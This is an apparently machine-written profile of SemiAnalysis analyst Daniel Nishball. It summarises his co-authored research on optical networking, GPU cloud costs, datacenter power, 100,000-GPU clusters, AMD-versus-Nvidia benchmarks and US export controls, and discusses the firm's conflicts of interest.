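# Daniel Nishball: career and work at SemiAnalysis

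## Nishball's role at SemiAnalysis and what is public about his earlier career

Daniel Nishball is Director of Research at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies AI chips, the datacenters that house them and the cost of computing. He and his colleagues have written about the networks inside AI datacenters, how Nvidia's and AMD's chips compare, and the companies that rent such chips out. His bylines use "Daniel", while the firm's staff page lists him as "Dan".

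On that page, SemiAnalysis lists his research areas as networking and optics, AI systems, and the systems and economics of "neoclouds", a kind of cloud company explained below. The rest of the entry is promotional and has little detail about his daily work. The ten pieces under his name are more informative, and include comparisons of Nvidia and AMD chips, a study of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, an article on Oracle's cloud business and a rating system for companies that rent out GPUs. He still held the title in 2026, when SemiAnalysis invited guests to an evening in Singapore with its team there and "our Director of Research, Dan Nishball".

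### The terms of his field

Developers train and run most AI models on GPUs (graphics processing units). These chips do thousands of simple calculations at once, and a neural network consists largely of such calculations. The GPUs mentioned most often below are Nvidia's H100 and its later Blackwell series.

A cluster is many GPUs joined by a fast network to work on one task. In training, each chip handles a share of the work and must exchange results with the others before the next step. A slow connection therefore leaves expensive chips idle, and a broken one can stop the whole job. SemiAnalysis, in a notice for a webinar on the problem, cited research from Meta in which the average time between failures was 7.9 hours with 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours with 16,384.

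Copper cable can link chips that are close together, but fast electrical signals fade over longer distances, so operators switch to glass fiber, which carries light. Each end of a fiber cable has a plug-in part called an optical transceiver, which converts electrical signals into light and back, so a big cluster needs a very large number of them. Co-packaged optics (CPO) is a competing design that does this conversion inside the chip's package, without the plug-in part.

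SemiAnalysis sells a model of which design will win and when, which matters a good deal to the companies that make the parts. According to a SemiAnalysis job advertisement, its networking analysts estimate the cost of switches, transceivers and connectors, and follow the shift from copper to optics. SemiAnalysis' *Archive* lists Nishball and Patrick Zhou in the byline of the July 2025 webinar that introduced the model.

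Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The two compete, and Nvidia has a stake in the outcome because some hyperscalers design their own AI chips. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues that Nvidia steers GPUs towards neoclouds to keep hyperscalers from controlling the market. The Chinese-language *SemiAnalysis创始人*, by 龙, reports this argument from a podcast interview.

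Whether a neocloud makes money depends on its total cost of ownership (TCO): everything it costs to buy, finance, house, power and run the equipment. Analysts often state it per GPU-hour, meaning one GPU for one hour. In simplified form,

TCO per GPU-hour = (yearly share of the purchase price + yearly financing cost + yearly running cost) ÷ 8,760 hours.

Two analysts can agree on the price of a GPU and still disagree about whether renting it out is a good business, because they may expect it to be rented for more or fewer hours or to last for more or fewer years. In an example with invented round numbers, one GPU, with its share of the server and the network, costs $50,000 and lasts five years, or $10,000 a year. Financing adds $3,000 a year, and space, power and staff add another $3,000. The total of $16,000 a year is about $1.83 per hour. If customers rent the GPU for only 70% of those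 hours, the owner needs about $2.61 per rented hour to break even. If the chip is obsolete after four years, the cost at full use rises to about $2.11 per hour.

Counting the GPUs is also difficult, because a company's announced, contracted, installed and available capacity can be very different. The neocloud analysts SemiAnalysis was hiring in 2026 would have to distinguish among the four.

### SemiAnalysis and its business

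Patel left a job at a financial firm and started SemiAnalysis alone in 2020. Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), a summary of a profile in The Information, attributes his first audience to detailed articles on chip companies such as MediaTek and a critical report on Tesla's Dojo D1 chip. By April 2026 the firm had 85 employees in 11 countries. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel said it had 90, including a large group of engineers from across the supply chain and another of former hedge fund employees.

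Most readers know SemiAnalysis through its newsletter, which had more than 250,000 subscribers in April 2026. Only a minority of them paid the $500 a year for full access. The firm now puts total subscribers above 318,000. Subscriptions bring in only a small part of its revenue, most of which comes from selling research and data to companies and investors. Wallstreetcn reported that SemiAnalysis expected to take in more than $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier.

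Each of the firm's industry models forecasts one part of the supply chain and is kept up to date. The model of AI chips and their memory, for example, uses factory equipment, the number of silicon wafers entering production and orders for chip packaging to forecast shipments for more than 60 customers. Clients can then estimate suppliers' revenue before the suppliers report it. A separate product, Core Research, is for stock-market investors, and SemiAnalysis describes it as weekly and occasional reports on shifts in the industry "and the equities tied to it". The firm also does consulting, which includes technical checks on chips, clusters and cloud companies for prospective investors.

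SemiAnalysis says in its job advertisements that its clients include hyperscalers, neoclouds, many of the largest hedge funds, private equity and venture capital firms, and government agencies.

### Clients and conflicts of interest

Nishball writes about hyperscalers, neoclouds and chipmakers, and companies of all three kinds buy SemiAnalysis's work. Wallstreetcn lists Nvidia as a customer and says the subjects of the firm's reports are often paying clients. In 2026 Nebius, a neocloud, commissioned a study from the firm.

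Some of the support comes as equipment. CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and others have reportedly donated more than $50 million of hardware for InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark of how fast and how cheaply different chips run AI models. The firm could hardly test so many systems without these donations. It publishes the settings it uses so that outsiders can rerun the tests, which makes a benchmark result easier to check than a forecast built on private conversations with suppliers.

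Patel holds shares in about 20 startups, including the AI lab Thinking Machines Lab. He also set up a vehicle to raise money for Fluidstack, a cloud company. ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating system for GPU clouds, gave Fluidstack a Gold rating. In reply, Patel points to Prime Intellect, another company he has invested in, which got only Bronze. Wallstreetcn also quotes a co-founder of Prime Intellect who believes Patel can act independently of his financial interests. One low rating is weak evidence either way, and the co-founder is not a neutral source because Patel invested in the company.

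Fluidstack is also at the center of a lawsuit. Wei Zhou, a former employee, alleges that Patel wanted him to put inside information about the company into SemiAnalysis research and fired him when he refused. Patel has sued in turn and says he fired Zhou for misconduct at work. Both declined to comment. Several clients called the firm to ask how it handles their information, according to Wallstreetcn, and SemiAnalysis planned to commission an outside report on this.

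Two episodes with Nvidia suggest that SemiAnalysis does not write to please its largest subjects. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his speech at the company's developer conference to praise Patel and InferenceX, which had rated Nvidia's chips highly. The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (2026) recounts that Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's coming Rubin chips days later. Patel also said Nvidia had once briefly barred him from its events after he published material it was about to present. But a bearish note can be valuable to investors, who are also clients, so SemiAnalysis could still gain from displeasing Nvidia.

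That summer the criticism extended to optics, one of Nishball's fields. In early June SemiAnalysis reported that yield problems and delays would push mass production of co-packaged optics back to 2028 or 2029, and shares in optical companies fell in Taiwan and the United States. At the end of the month SemiAnalysis and the fund company Tema launched an exchange-traded fund focused on optics. TechNews' *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026) reported that the firm was then accused of acting as both player and referee. The order of events explains the suspicion, but it does not show that the June forecast was wrong or that anyone wrote it to move prices. On 29 July an entity named SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I filed a notice with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026). The entity claimed two exemptions that private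 investment funds commonly use to avoid registering as investment companies.

The firm's published rules deal mainly with trading by staff. SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* requires employees to get approval before every personal trade. It also restricts their trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities, and in any others that feature prominently in the firm's recent or planned articles. Staff train each year on handling inside information. SemiAnalysis issues no buy or sell ratings or target prices. The newsletter's version, SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies*, is nearly identical but lacks the sentence on approval before each trade.

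SemiAnalysis is not a member of FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, but says its research practices meet FINRA's standards. Those practices include a review before publication by a supervisory analyst, someone qualified to approve investment research. The review covers research for institutional investors but expressly excludes the newsletter, where Nishball's public articles appear. Neither version of the policy has a rule on writing about a paying client or mentions stakes in private startups.

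Someone outside the firm could reproduce some of the findings in Nishball's articles, such as a measured chip speed or a cost calculated from stated prices, and so check them regardless of who pays the firm. Readers have to rely much more on trust when the articles forecast shipments or delays.

### Earlier career and start date

Nishball's staff page lists no earlier employers, education or start date. No public professional profile, conference speaker page or event notice appears to provide these details.

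SemiAnalysis does publish such details about other staff. Its page on Jeff Koch, who covers chipmaking equipment, lists seven years at ASML and Cymer and an engineering degree from Cornell. It also lists a finance degree and the brokerages Needham and Stifel for Nick Doyle, an analyst on the Core Research team. Jordan Nanos came from the computer maker HPE, according to his speaker page at QCon AI Boston.

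Nishball's earliest known byline is on *Nvidia's Optical Ascent*, a SemiAnalysis article he wrote with Patel, dated 23 August 2023. He may have joined the staff before then, or written it as an outside contributor and joined later.

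## August 2023 to May 2024: first articles on optical networking and GPU cloud costs

Nishball's first known article, *Nvidia's Ramp* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2023), came out on 20 August 2023 and forecast how many GPUs Nvidia would ship and at what price. His second, *Nvidia's Optical Ascent*, followed three days later. Patel had covered the same supply chain earlier that summer, with Myron Xie and Gerald Wong in *AI Capacity Constraints* (2023) and *AI Expansion* (2023), and with Xie and colleagues in *Energizing AI* (2023), published on 1 August.

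*Nvidia's Ramp* examined a question that puzzled investors at the time: why many of the companies expected to profit from the enormous demand for GPUs had so far benefited little. One reason was delay, which the three authors illustrated with a deliberately exaggerated timeline. Nvidia orders chips in March and records the revenue in July, after the chipmaker TSMC has produced them and two other firms have built them into boards. The server maker Super Micro records its sale in October, and CoreWeave starts renting out the servers in November. Other companies had less to gain from AI than their share prices implied, and the authors called these disappointments "AI head-fakes".

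### The network and its suppliers

In *Nvidia's Optical Ascent*, Patel and Nishball argued that the network often limits how fast a group of GPUs can work. Buyers therefore spend more on it than on anything except the chips. A week later, in *Broadcom’s Google TPU Revenue Explosion, Networking Boom, VMWare Integration*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) also ranked networking second to chips in spending. They called Broadcom the second-largest AI chip company by revenue, mainly because it supplied Google's in-house AI chips.

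GPUs were scarce, and Nvidia decided who got them. Patel and Nishball wrote that Nvidia was using this power to sell customers its switches and optical transceivers as well. They expected the bundling to bring Nvidia more than $1 billion in optics sales over the following 12 months.

Patel and Nishball expected some of the demand to come from a special version of Nvidia's H100 system, which extended NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, from inside a server to the links between servers. Each eight-GPU server would get 3.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, eight times the usual amount. Joining 32 of these servers, or 256 GPUs, could take up to 1,152 transceivers, or 4.5 per GPU. Patel and Nishball expected larger volumes in ordinary networks, so their sales forecast did not rest mainly on this system. Seven months later, Nishball and two colleagues wrote that Nvidia had yet to deploy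 the NVLink network.

They were skeptical about several transceiver suppliers that investors favored. Lumentum, which makes lasers, had forecast quarterly revenue of $300 million to $325 million, below the roughly $367 million that banks expected. Coherent had talked up AI demand but left several hundred million dollars of it out of its official forecast. They considered Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese company whose shares had risen 350% that year, a real winner, but thought some forecasts of its volumes, at more than 10 million units, were too high. Nvidia had chosen a different supplier for its own purchases in late 2023.

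*Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) divided AI developers into the "GPU-rich", a handful of firms with more than 20,000 high-end GPUs each, and the "GPU-poor", who had far fewer. The GPU-poor included well-known companies such as Hugging Face and Databricks. Patel and Nishball thought that much of the work done with so few chips was wasted effort, and they described European startups as completely uncompetitive. They expected Google to use five times GPT-4's training computation by the end of the year.

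Their later work suggests that last judgment was too sweeping. In *Inference Race To The Bottom*, published in December, Patel and Nishball (2023) counted Mistral, a French startup with fewer than 20 people, among five companies besides OpenAI with models that could beat GPT-3.5 on a variety of benchmarks. Mistral was competing, though it had not caught up with the leaders, since GPT-3.5 was no longer OpenAI's best model.

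### The cost of a GPU-hour

By late 2023, more than a dozen companies hoping to start GPU clouds had sent SemiAnalysis their funding proposals. On 4 December, Patel and Nishball (2023) published *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, which set out why so many newcomers thought they could compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Software was part of the reason, because an ordinary cloud company has to offer databases, many kinds of storage and strict separation between customers who share a machine. Customers who rent GPUs for AI usually take whole servers for long periods and need little of this. Patel and Nishball pointed out that Amazon had trained Titan, its best model, with Nvidia's software even though Amazon sells a competing product.

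The larger reason was cost. Patel and Nishball compared a server built around CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, with one holding eight H100s. Both were in a colocation facility, a datacenter that rents out space, power and cooling. They split each server's monthly cost into capital, which covers buying and financing the equipment, and hosting, which covers running it there. The totals and shares below are calculated from their figures.

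| Monthly cost | CPU server | GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $301 | $7,025 |
| Hosting | $220 | $1,871 |
| Total | $521 | $8,896 |
| Hosting as a share of the total | 42% | 21% |

The GPU server costs more than eight times as much to host as the CPU server, but more than 23 times as much to buy and finance. Nvidia's high profit margins are the main cause of this difference.

To get the TCO per GPU-hour, divide the monthly total by the number of GPUs in the server and by the hours in a month, about 730:

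($7,025 + $1,871) ÷ (8 × 730) ≈ $1.52.

Patel and Nishball put the figure at $1.525, for an operator who runs a fairly poor datacenter and borrows at 13% interest. The best deals for customers were then around $2 an hour, and some desperate customers paid more than $3. At $2, the operator would earn about 47 cents on each hour sold and break even by selling roughly 76% of the available hours.

Hyperscalers are good at keeping hosting costs down. One measure of this is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a datacenter uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. The hyperscalers were approaching the ideal value of 1, while most colocation facilities were at about 1.4 or higher. But hosting is a smaller share of the cost of a GPU server than of a CPU server, so cheaper hosting saves proportionally less. If, for illustration, a hyperscaler could host any server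 for 30% less, its total cost would fall by 13% for the CPU server and by 6% for the GPU server. This roughly halves the hyperscaler's advantage, so newcomers can compete more easily in GPU servers, though still at a disadvantage.

Patel and Nishball concluded that capital was the only real barrier to entry, apart from the need for a good relationship with Nvidia. They warned that their model was simplified and that many of its assumptions did not match the colocation market at the time. CoreWeave, for example, had pitched some people an eight-year equipment lifetime, which Patel and Nishball called "utter nonsense".

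High profits are unlikely to last in a market that anyone with enough money can enter. In *$2 H100s*, a later article for the newsletter Latent Space, Eugene wrote that the H100 rental market had gone from shortage at $8 an hour to oversupply at $2. His starting price is so far above the $2 to $3 of December 2023 that the two articles probably describe different contracts or different times. Besides new competition, he blamed customers reselling reserved capacity, more developers adapting free models instead of training their own, and fewer new companies building large models from scratch.

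The market later reversed again, and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel discussed why an H100 was by then worth more than it had been three years before. That makes an eight-year life seem less absurd, although three years of good prices are weak evidence of a chip's value in years six to eight. Nishball and Dylan Patel wrote about these businesses at greater length in their "neocloud playbook" of October 2024.

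### Power as the limit on growth

Hosting may be a small part of GPU cloud costs, but GPUs need a datacenter with enough power to run them. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, published on 13 March 2024, Patel, Nishball and Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros argued that a lack of datacenter capacity was holding back the growth of AI. It was Nishball's first known article with Eliahou Ontiveros.

They started from each chip's power needs. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but the processors, memory, network equipment and storage around it bring the total to 1,389 watts per GPU. A cluster of 20,480 GPUs therefore needs 28.4 megawatts of capacity for its equipment. They assumed that the equipment would draw 80% of this on average and that the datacenter had a PUE of 1.25. The two adjustments cancel out, so the cluster would take about 28.4 megawatts from the grid. At the average US price of 8.3 cents per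 kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $20.7 million a year.

That is less than 12 cents per GPU-hour, which is little compared with the $1.525 in the earlier article. On the same assumptions, a PUE of 1.1 instead of 1.4 would save the operator less than 3 cents. An operator can therefore afford to pay more for electricity, but it cannot use GPUs that it has no power to run.

Existing buildings were poorly suited to GPU clusters. Most colocation facilities could supply about 12 kilowatts to each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, which was enough for only one eight-GPU H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts. Operators could leave whole rows of racks empty and redirect their power to the others. The extra floor space would add only 2% to 3% to the cost of a cluster, but the building would still need enough total power and cooling. Operators also could not easily spread the GPUs used for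 training across several sites. As a rule of thumb, racks had to be within 30 meters of the center of the network, partly because transceivers for longer distances cost much more. Meta had stopped work on planned datacenters to redesign them for AI.

The article estimated worldwide demand for datacenter capacity by combining SemiAnalysis's forecast of chip shipments with data on more than 3,500 datacenters in North America and regional estimates for the rest of the world. It projected that demand would rise from 49 gigawatts in 2023 to 96 in 2026, with AI accounting for about 40 of the 96. US capacity would have to triple between 2023 and 2027. These estimates assumed that operators could install all the chips, but the article forecast a less smooth buildout because of a coming power shortage.

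They also argued against more extreme claims. Elon Musk had said that the AI computing power coming online was growing tenfold every six months. Patel and colleagues put the growth of total capacity at 50% to 60% per quarter, or about 2.3 to 2.6 times in six months. Others, citing research from before the spread of AI chips, had warned that datacenters could use 24% of the world's electricity by 2030. The article's forecast was 4.5%. Patel and colleagues thought the International Energy Agency's figures were too low, however. They expected AI datacenters to need more than 10 gigawatts by early 2025, a level that the agency's figures implied for 2026.

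Datacenters and their power supply became Eliahou Ontiveros's main area. He had written with Patel about other hardware that same month, but in October 2024 he was the lead author of *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024), which covered the electrical systems of datacenters. He was still writing on the subject in May 2026, when he and five others covered a new way of distributing power in *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* (Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang, 2026).

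### Copper cables and the number of transceivers

In March 2024 Nvidia presented the GB200 NVL72, a rack of chips linked closely enough to act as one large computer. It contained 72 Blackwell GPUs, compared with eight in a standard server, and 5,184 copper cables carried the NVLink connections among them. Jensen Huang told the audience that optical parts would have used 20 kilowatts for the same job. Some investors in optical companies panicked because they thought clusters would now need fewer transceivers per GPU.

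A week after the speech, on 25 March, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia’s Optical Boogeyman*, replied that the ratio had not changed. Their explanation depends on the fact that a GPU cluster has three separate networks:

- The front-end network is an ordinary Ethernet network, with one network card for every two or four GPUs.
- The scale-up network uses NVLink to join a small group of GPUs very closely. The group was eight GPUs in a standard H100 server and 72 in the new rack.
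- The scale-out network connects these groups into a large cluster. Each GPU has its own network card.

The copper cables were part of the scale-up network. In a standard H100 server, that network stayed inside the machine and used no transceivers, so the new rack's copper cables did not replace any. On the scale-out network, both systems had one port per GPU, with eight ports in the H100 server and 72 in the new rack. The total number of transceivers would still rise as customers built larger clusters.

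A customer who bought a single rack could leave its scale-out ports empty, having nothing to connect them to. But Patel and Nishball thought such a customer would do better to buy ordinary eight-GPU systems. They added that owners often repurpose equipment and would want to keep the ports available.

The investors were partly right. If Nvidia had extended NVLink across many servers with optics, as in the special H100 system of August 2023, each GPU could have needed several more transceivers. Using copper removed that possible source of growth, but it didn't reduce suppliers' existing sales, because few if any customers had bought the optical version.

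Patel and Nishball expected a different product to sharply reduce the number of transceivers and to ship in volume in 2025. They saw it as a real threat to transceiver makers but named it only for paying subscribers. Nishball's work on co-packaged optics came later.

### Other articles and co-authors

Nishball and Patel also applied their cost model to inference (running a trained model to answer users). *Inference Race To The Bottom* compared the cost of running one of Mistral's models on different chips. They then examined the economics of the chip startup Groq on 21 February 2024, and compared versions of Blackwell by performance and total cost of ownership on 10 April. SemiAnalysis credits the Groq and Blackwell articles to the two of them, and a 2 April assessment of Intel to a larger team.

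On May 7, SemiAnalysis published their article *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, about OpenAI's position against Microsoft and other rivals. On May 30, it published *How Dell Is Beating Supermicro*, which they wrote with Caleb Goh.

Nishball is credited on at least 15 articles from August 2023 to May 2024. Patel is the first author of every one, and eight are by the two of them alone. Xie worked on five, and Eliahou Ontiveros and Jeff Koch worked on two each. The larger teams mostly wrote about chip companies and manufacturing. For example, *Arm and a Leg* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) discusses how the chip designer Arm could charge more for its technology. The articles on optics, cloud costs and inference costs are nearly all by Patel and Nishball alone, which fits the specialties SemiAnalysis now lists for Nishball, although the bylines don't show who did which part of the work.

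The total could be higher, because his record has a gap between 14 September and 4 December 2023. During that gap, Patel wrote *Amazon Anthropic* (2023) alone and *Nvidia’s Plans To Crush Competition* (2023) with Xie. SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* lists eight more titles from those months without their authors.

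## June 2024 to December 2025: large clusters, chip comparisons and Huawei

Until mid-2024 Nishball wrote mostly about single aspects of a GPU cluster, such as its transceivers, its power supply or its cost per hour. From June 2024 he and his co-authors also covered the design of whole clusters, tested rival chips against each other and wrote about US export controls.

### Clusters of 100,000 GPUs

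In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, published on 17 June 2024, Patel and Nishball (2024) largely agreed with some people in the industry that AI had stagnated since GPT-4. They blamed a lack of hardware, since nobody had yet put much more computation into a single model. Microsoft and OpenAI, xAI and Meta were racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, each with over $4 billion of servers. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 older chips in 90 to 100 days. Patel and Nishball estimated that 100,000 H100s could do the same job in four days.

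Such a cluster needs about 150 megawatts for its equipment, five times as much as El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at a US national laboratory. Patel and Nishball estimated that it would use 1.59 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, costing $124 million. That is an average of about 181 megawatts, so the figure presumably includes cooling. The yearly bill is only about 3% of the price of the servers, which fits their earlier finding that power is harder to find than to pay for. No single datacenter building had 150 megawatts to spare, so companies planned to spread each cluster over a campus. xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis because it had few other options.

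Longer connections need more expensive transceivers. The cheapest reach about 50 meters, those that reach 500 meters to 2 kilometers can cost 2.5 times as much, and those for longer distances cost over ten times as much. Operators therefore build "islands" of GPUs, with faster connections within islands than between them. In one of Meta's designs, the connections between islands had a seventh of the bandwidth of those within them.

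Labs fit the training job to this layout. A model of GPT-4's size can take up 10.8 terabytes of memory during training, as much as 135 H100s hold, so they divide the work in three ways at once:

- Tensor parallelism splits every layer of the model across several GPUs. These GPUs exchange results many times per layer, so labs keep them inside one server.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each server different layers, and each server passes its output to the next. Labs do this within an island.
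- Data parallelism gives each copy of the model a different part of the training data. The copies have less to exchange, so the slower connections between islands are good enough.

Patel and Nishball also expected hyperscalers to abandon InfiniBand, Nvidia's specialized network technology, for Ethernet. An InfiniBand switch had 64 ports, half as many as competing Ethernet switches from Broadcom and Nvidia. To connect 100,000 GPUs at full speed, an operator would therefore need four levels of switches with InfiniBand instead of three with Ethernet, as well as one-third more transceivers. Broadcom's switches were the cheapest choice, but only for customers with engineers who could adapt Nvidia's communication software to them.

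Failures are frequent in a cluster of this size even if each part is reliable. Suppose that the link between a GPU and the network lasts five years on average. With 100,000 links, the expected time to the first failure is

5 years ÷ 100,000 ≈ 26 minutes.

Four months later, Patel and Nishball reported that a top operator with 512 H100s typically went seven days between failures. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have one about every 52 minutes. The 26-minute figure may therefore be pessimistic for a well-run cluster, but only by about a factor of two.

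Labs usually protect against failures by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints. If a lab saves one every 100 steps and each step takes two seconds, a failure can destroy up to 229 GPU-days of work. A faster method keeps spare servers running. When a server fails, a spare copies the latest state of the model from the memory of other GPUs in about 1.6 seconds, so the lab loses at most about four GPU-days. Most leading labs had adopted this method, but many smaller companies had not.

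Patel and Nishball wrote that without it, a 100,000-GPU cluster would spend more time restarting than training. The lost steps take up at most 3.3 of every 26 minutes, so this conclusion holds only if each restart takes roughly another ten minutes or more.

### One model, several sites

Labs were planning clusters of more than 300,000 GPUs for 2025. On 4 September, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) argued in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that construction times, permits and power would make it very hard to run a training job of that size at one site. Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several datacenters. It was also expanding four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska to a combined capacity of about a gigawatt by 2026. One of the campuses was about 50 miles from the others. Microsoft and OpenAI planned to connect very large campuses across the country.

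Distance is a problem because labs train synchronously. Before each new step, the copies of the model average the changes each has calculated, so all must wait for the slowest. A signal in optical fiber takes 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, and telecom equipment adds to the delay.

One chip that runs 10% slow slows the whole training job by 10%. In a training run at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, a growing number of slightly slow chips cut useful work from 40% of the hardware's theoretical maximum to 30%. With a million GPUs, the same loss would be like leaving 250,000 idle.

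Adding GPUs helps less and less, as Amdahl's law describes. If a share *s* of the work cannot be split up, *N* GPUs are faster than one GPU by a factor of

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*).

If *s* is 0.1%, for example, 100,000 GPUs are 990 times as fast as one, while 200,000 are only 995 times as fast.

One remedy is to synchronize less often over longer distances, so buildings on the same campus could exchange results frequently, campuses in the same region less often, and distant regions least often. Another is asynchronous training, in which each copy of the model sends its changes to a central server without waiting for the others. Google described this method in 2012, but developers gave it up because newer kinds of models did not train reliably with it. Patel and colleagues believed that the industry was returning to it and that OpenAI would solve the reliability problem, but they did not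 explain how.

Patel and colleagues expected delay to be a more lasting obstacle than bandwidth, because the speed of light limits how far delay can be reduced. Companies can add bandwidth fairly cheaply, since most of the cost of a fiber route is permits and digging rather than the fiber. A model with 100 trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, would take up 400 terabytes. Sending it would take 0.64 seconds at 5 petabits per second, a speed they considered realistic between campuses in one region. They thought the buildout could help telecom suppliers, including Lumentum and Coherent, whose AI prospects Patel and Nishball had doubted a year earlier.

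Meanwhile, single sites kept growing. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis described xAI's first Colossus cluster, with about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer chips, as the largest in full operation apart from Google's. Nishball was not among the authors. The research group Epoch AI later sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concluded that developers would probably build multi-gigawatt datacenters first. Training across the country may therefore be less urgent than it seemed in 2024.

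### What a neocloud's cluster contains and costs

In *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, published on 3 October 2024, Patel and Nishball (2024) gave aspiring cloud companies step-by-step instructions for a much smaller cluster of 1,024 H100s. They divided the market into hyperscalers, four neocloud "giants" (CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda Labs and Nebius), a few dozen emerging neoclouds, and brokers that own no GPUs. They expected neoclouds to grow to more than a third of total GPU demand. Even Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month with them.

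The cluster has 128 servers with eight GPUs each, plus eight servers for storage. It has a front-end network, a scale-out network (which Patel and Nishball here call the back-end network) and a separate network that lets staff monitor the machines.

Patel and Nishball warned that Nvidia and the server makers try to sell newcomers more than they need. A cheaper CPU, half the usual memory and the removal of two expensive network processors would cut the price of a server from $270,000 to $256,400. They also compared three alternatives to Nvidia's standard back-end network:

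| Back-end design | Saving | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A switch in each server rack, with copper cables to the servers | 34.8% | Much more congestion |
| Switch racks side by side, with copper cables between the switches | 24.9% | Thick cables can block airflow |
| The same, with half the bandwidth between the two levels of switches | 31.6% | The operator must keep each customer's servers close together |

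They recommended the third design. With their other changes, it reduced the cost of the cluster from about $318,000 to $283,000 per server, excluding storage. This saved about $4.5 million across all 128 servers, or about 10 cents per GPU-hour over five years before financing. Patel and Nishball still advised neoclouds to buy Nvidia's network equipment, though it was not the cheapest, partly because many customers wrongly assumed that other Ethernet was much slower.

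Many neoclouds also ran their clusters badly. If an operator leaves out two pieces of software, GPUs in different servers exchange data at 80 gigabits per second instead of 391. Some companies set up their networks so poorly that customers could see one another's servers. Most neoclouds skipped the weeks of testing under heat and load that expose faulty parts. Patel and Nishball called Crusoe and TogetherAI the "gold standard". They also invited readers to contact SemiAnalysis for help with designing clusters and negotiating prices, so the firm had a commercial interest in showing how much a good design could save.

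A saving of 10 cents an hour mattered more as rental prices fell. Patel and Nishball reported that the price of renting H100s without a long-term contract had fallen meaningfully in the previous month alone. The following January, Nishball and six co-authors wrote that H100 prices were "tanking". Prices did not rise again until 2026.

On 26 March 2025 Nishball and four colleagues introduced the ClusterMAX ratings, which SemiAnalysis said covered more than 90% of the market by rental value.

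### Comparisons of AMD, Nvidia and other chips

On 22 December, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) published the results of five months of tests in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*. In matrix multiplication, the main calculation in training, they measured about 620 trillion operations per second for AMD's MI300X and 720 trillion for Nvidia's H100. They blamed AMD's faulty software, because on paper the MI300X had a higher top speed (1,307 trillion, compared with 989 trillion), as well as more memory and a lower total cost of ownership. At AMD's request, they delayed the article to include results from an experimental version of the software, but they told readers to judge both companies by their public releases.

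The answer was less clear for inference. In *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025), Nishball and his three co-authors found after six months of tests that performance varied with the task. In *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), he and his two co-authors from the MI300X tests reported that Amazon was installing 400,000 of its in-house Trainium2 chips for the AI company Anthropic.

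In August 2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) used tests on more than 2,000 H100s to compare the cost and energy of training on the H100 and the GB200 NVL72. Patel and Nishball considered the choice less simple than Nvidia suggested, and their concerns included the GB200's unreliability. In June 2024 they had warned that a single failed GPU or transceiver could disable all 72 GPUs in the new rack.

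### Export controls and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

On 13 January 2025 the US government published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, rules meant to keep advanced AI chips from reaching China through other countries. Two days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) and four colleagues analyzed the rules in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*.

Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could buy chips for use in those countries without a quota. The framework effectively banned sales to 23 countries under arms embargoes, including China, and to Macau. Most other countries would each get a quota equal to 49,901 H100s until 2027. The quota counted computing power, so it allowed only about 13,166 of Nvidia's upcoming GB300s. One company could use up the quota by investing around $1 billion.

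Approved companies could exceed the quotas, and Patel and colleagues expected the large US hyperscalers to win approval most easily. They called the result "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Oracle had reason to object because its planned foreign datacenters put it far over the limits for approved companies. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Oracle executive Glueck (2025) had already described the plan as one of the most destructive policies ever to hit the US technology industry.

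Patel and colleagues thought the framework made sense if AI would soon decide which country leads the world, but would harm American competitiveness if AI's effects took longer. They also pointed out that a customer could buy the equivalent of 1,699 H100s a year without a license, so smugglers could place many small orders through shell companies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

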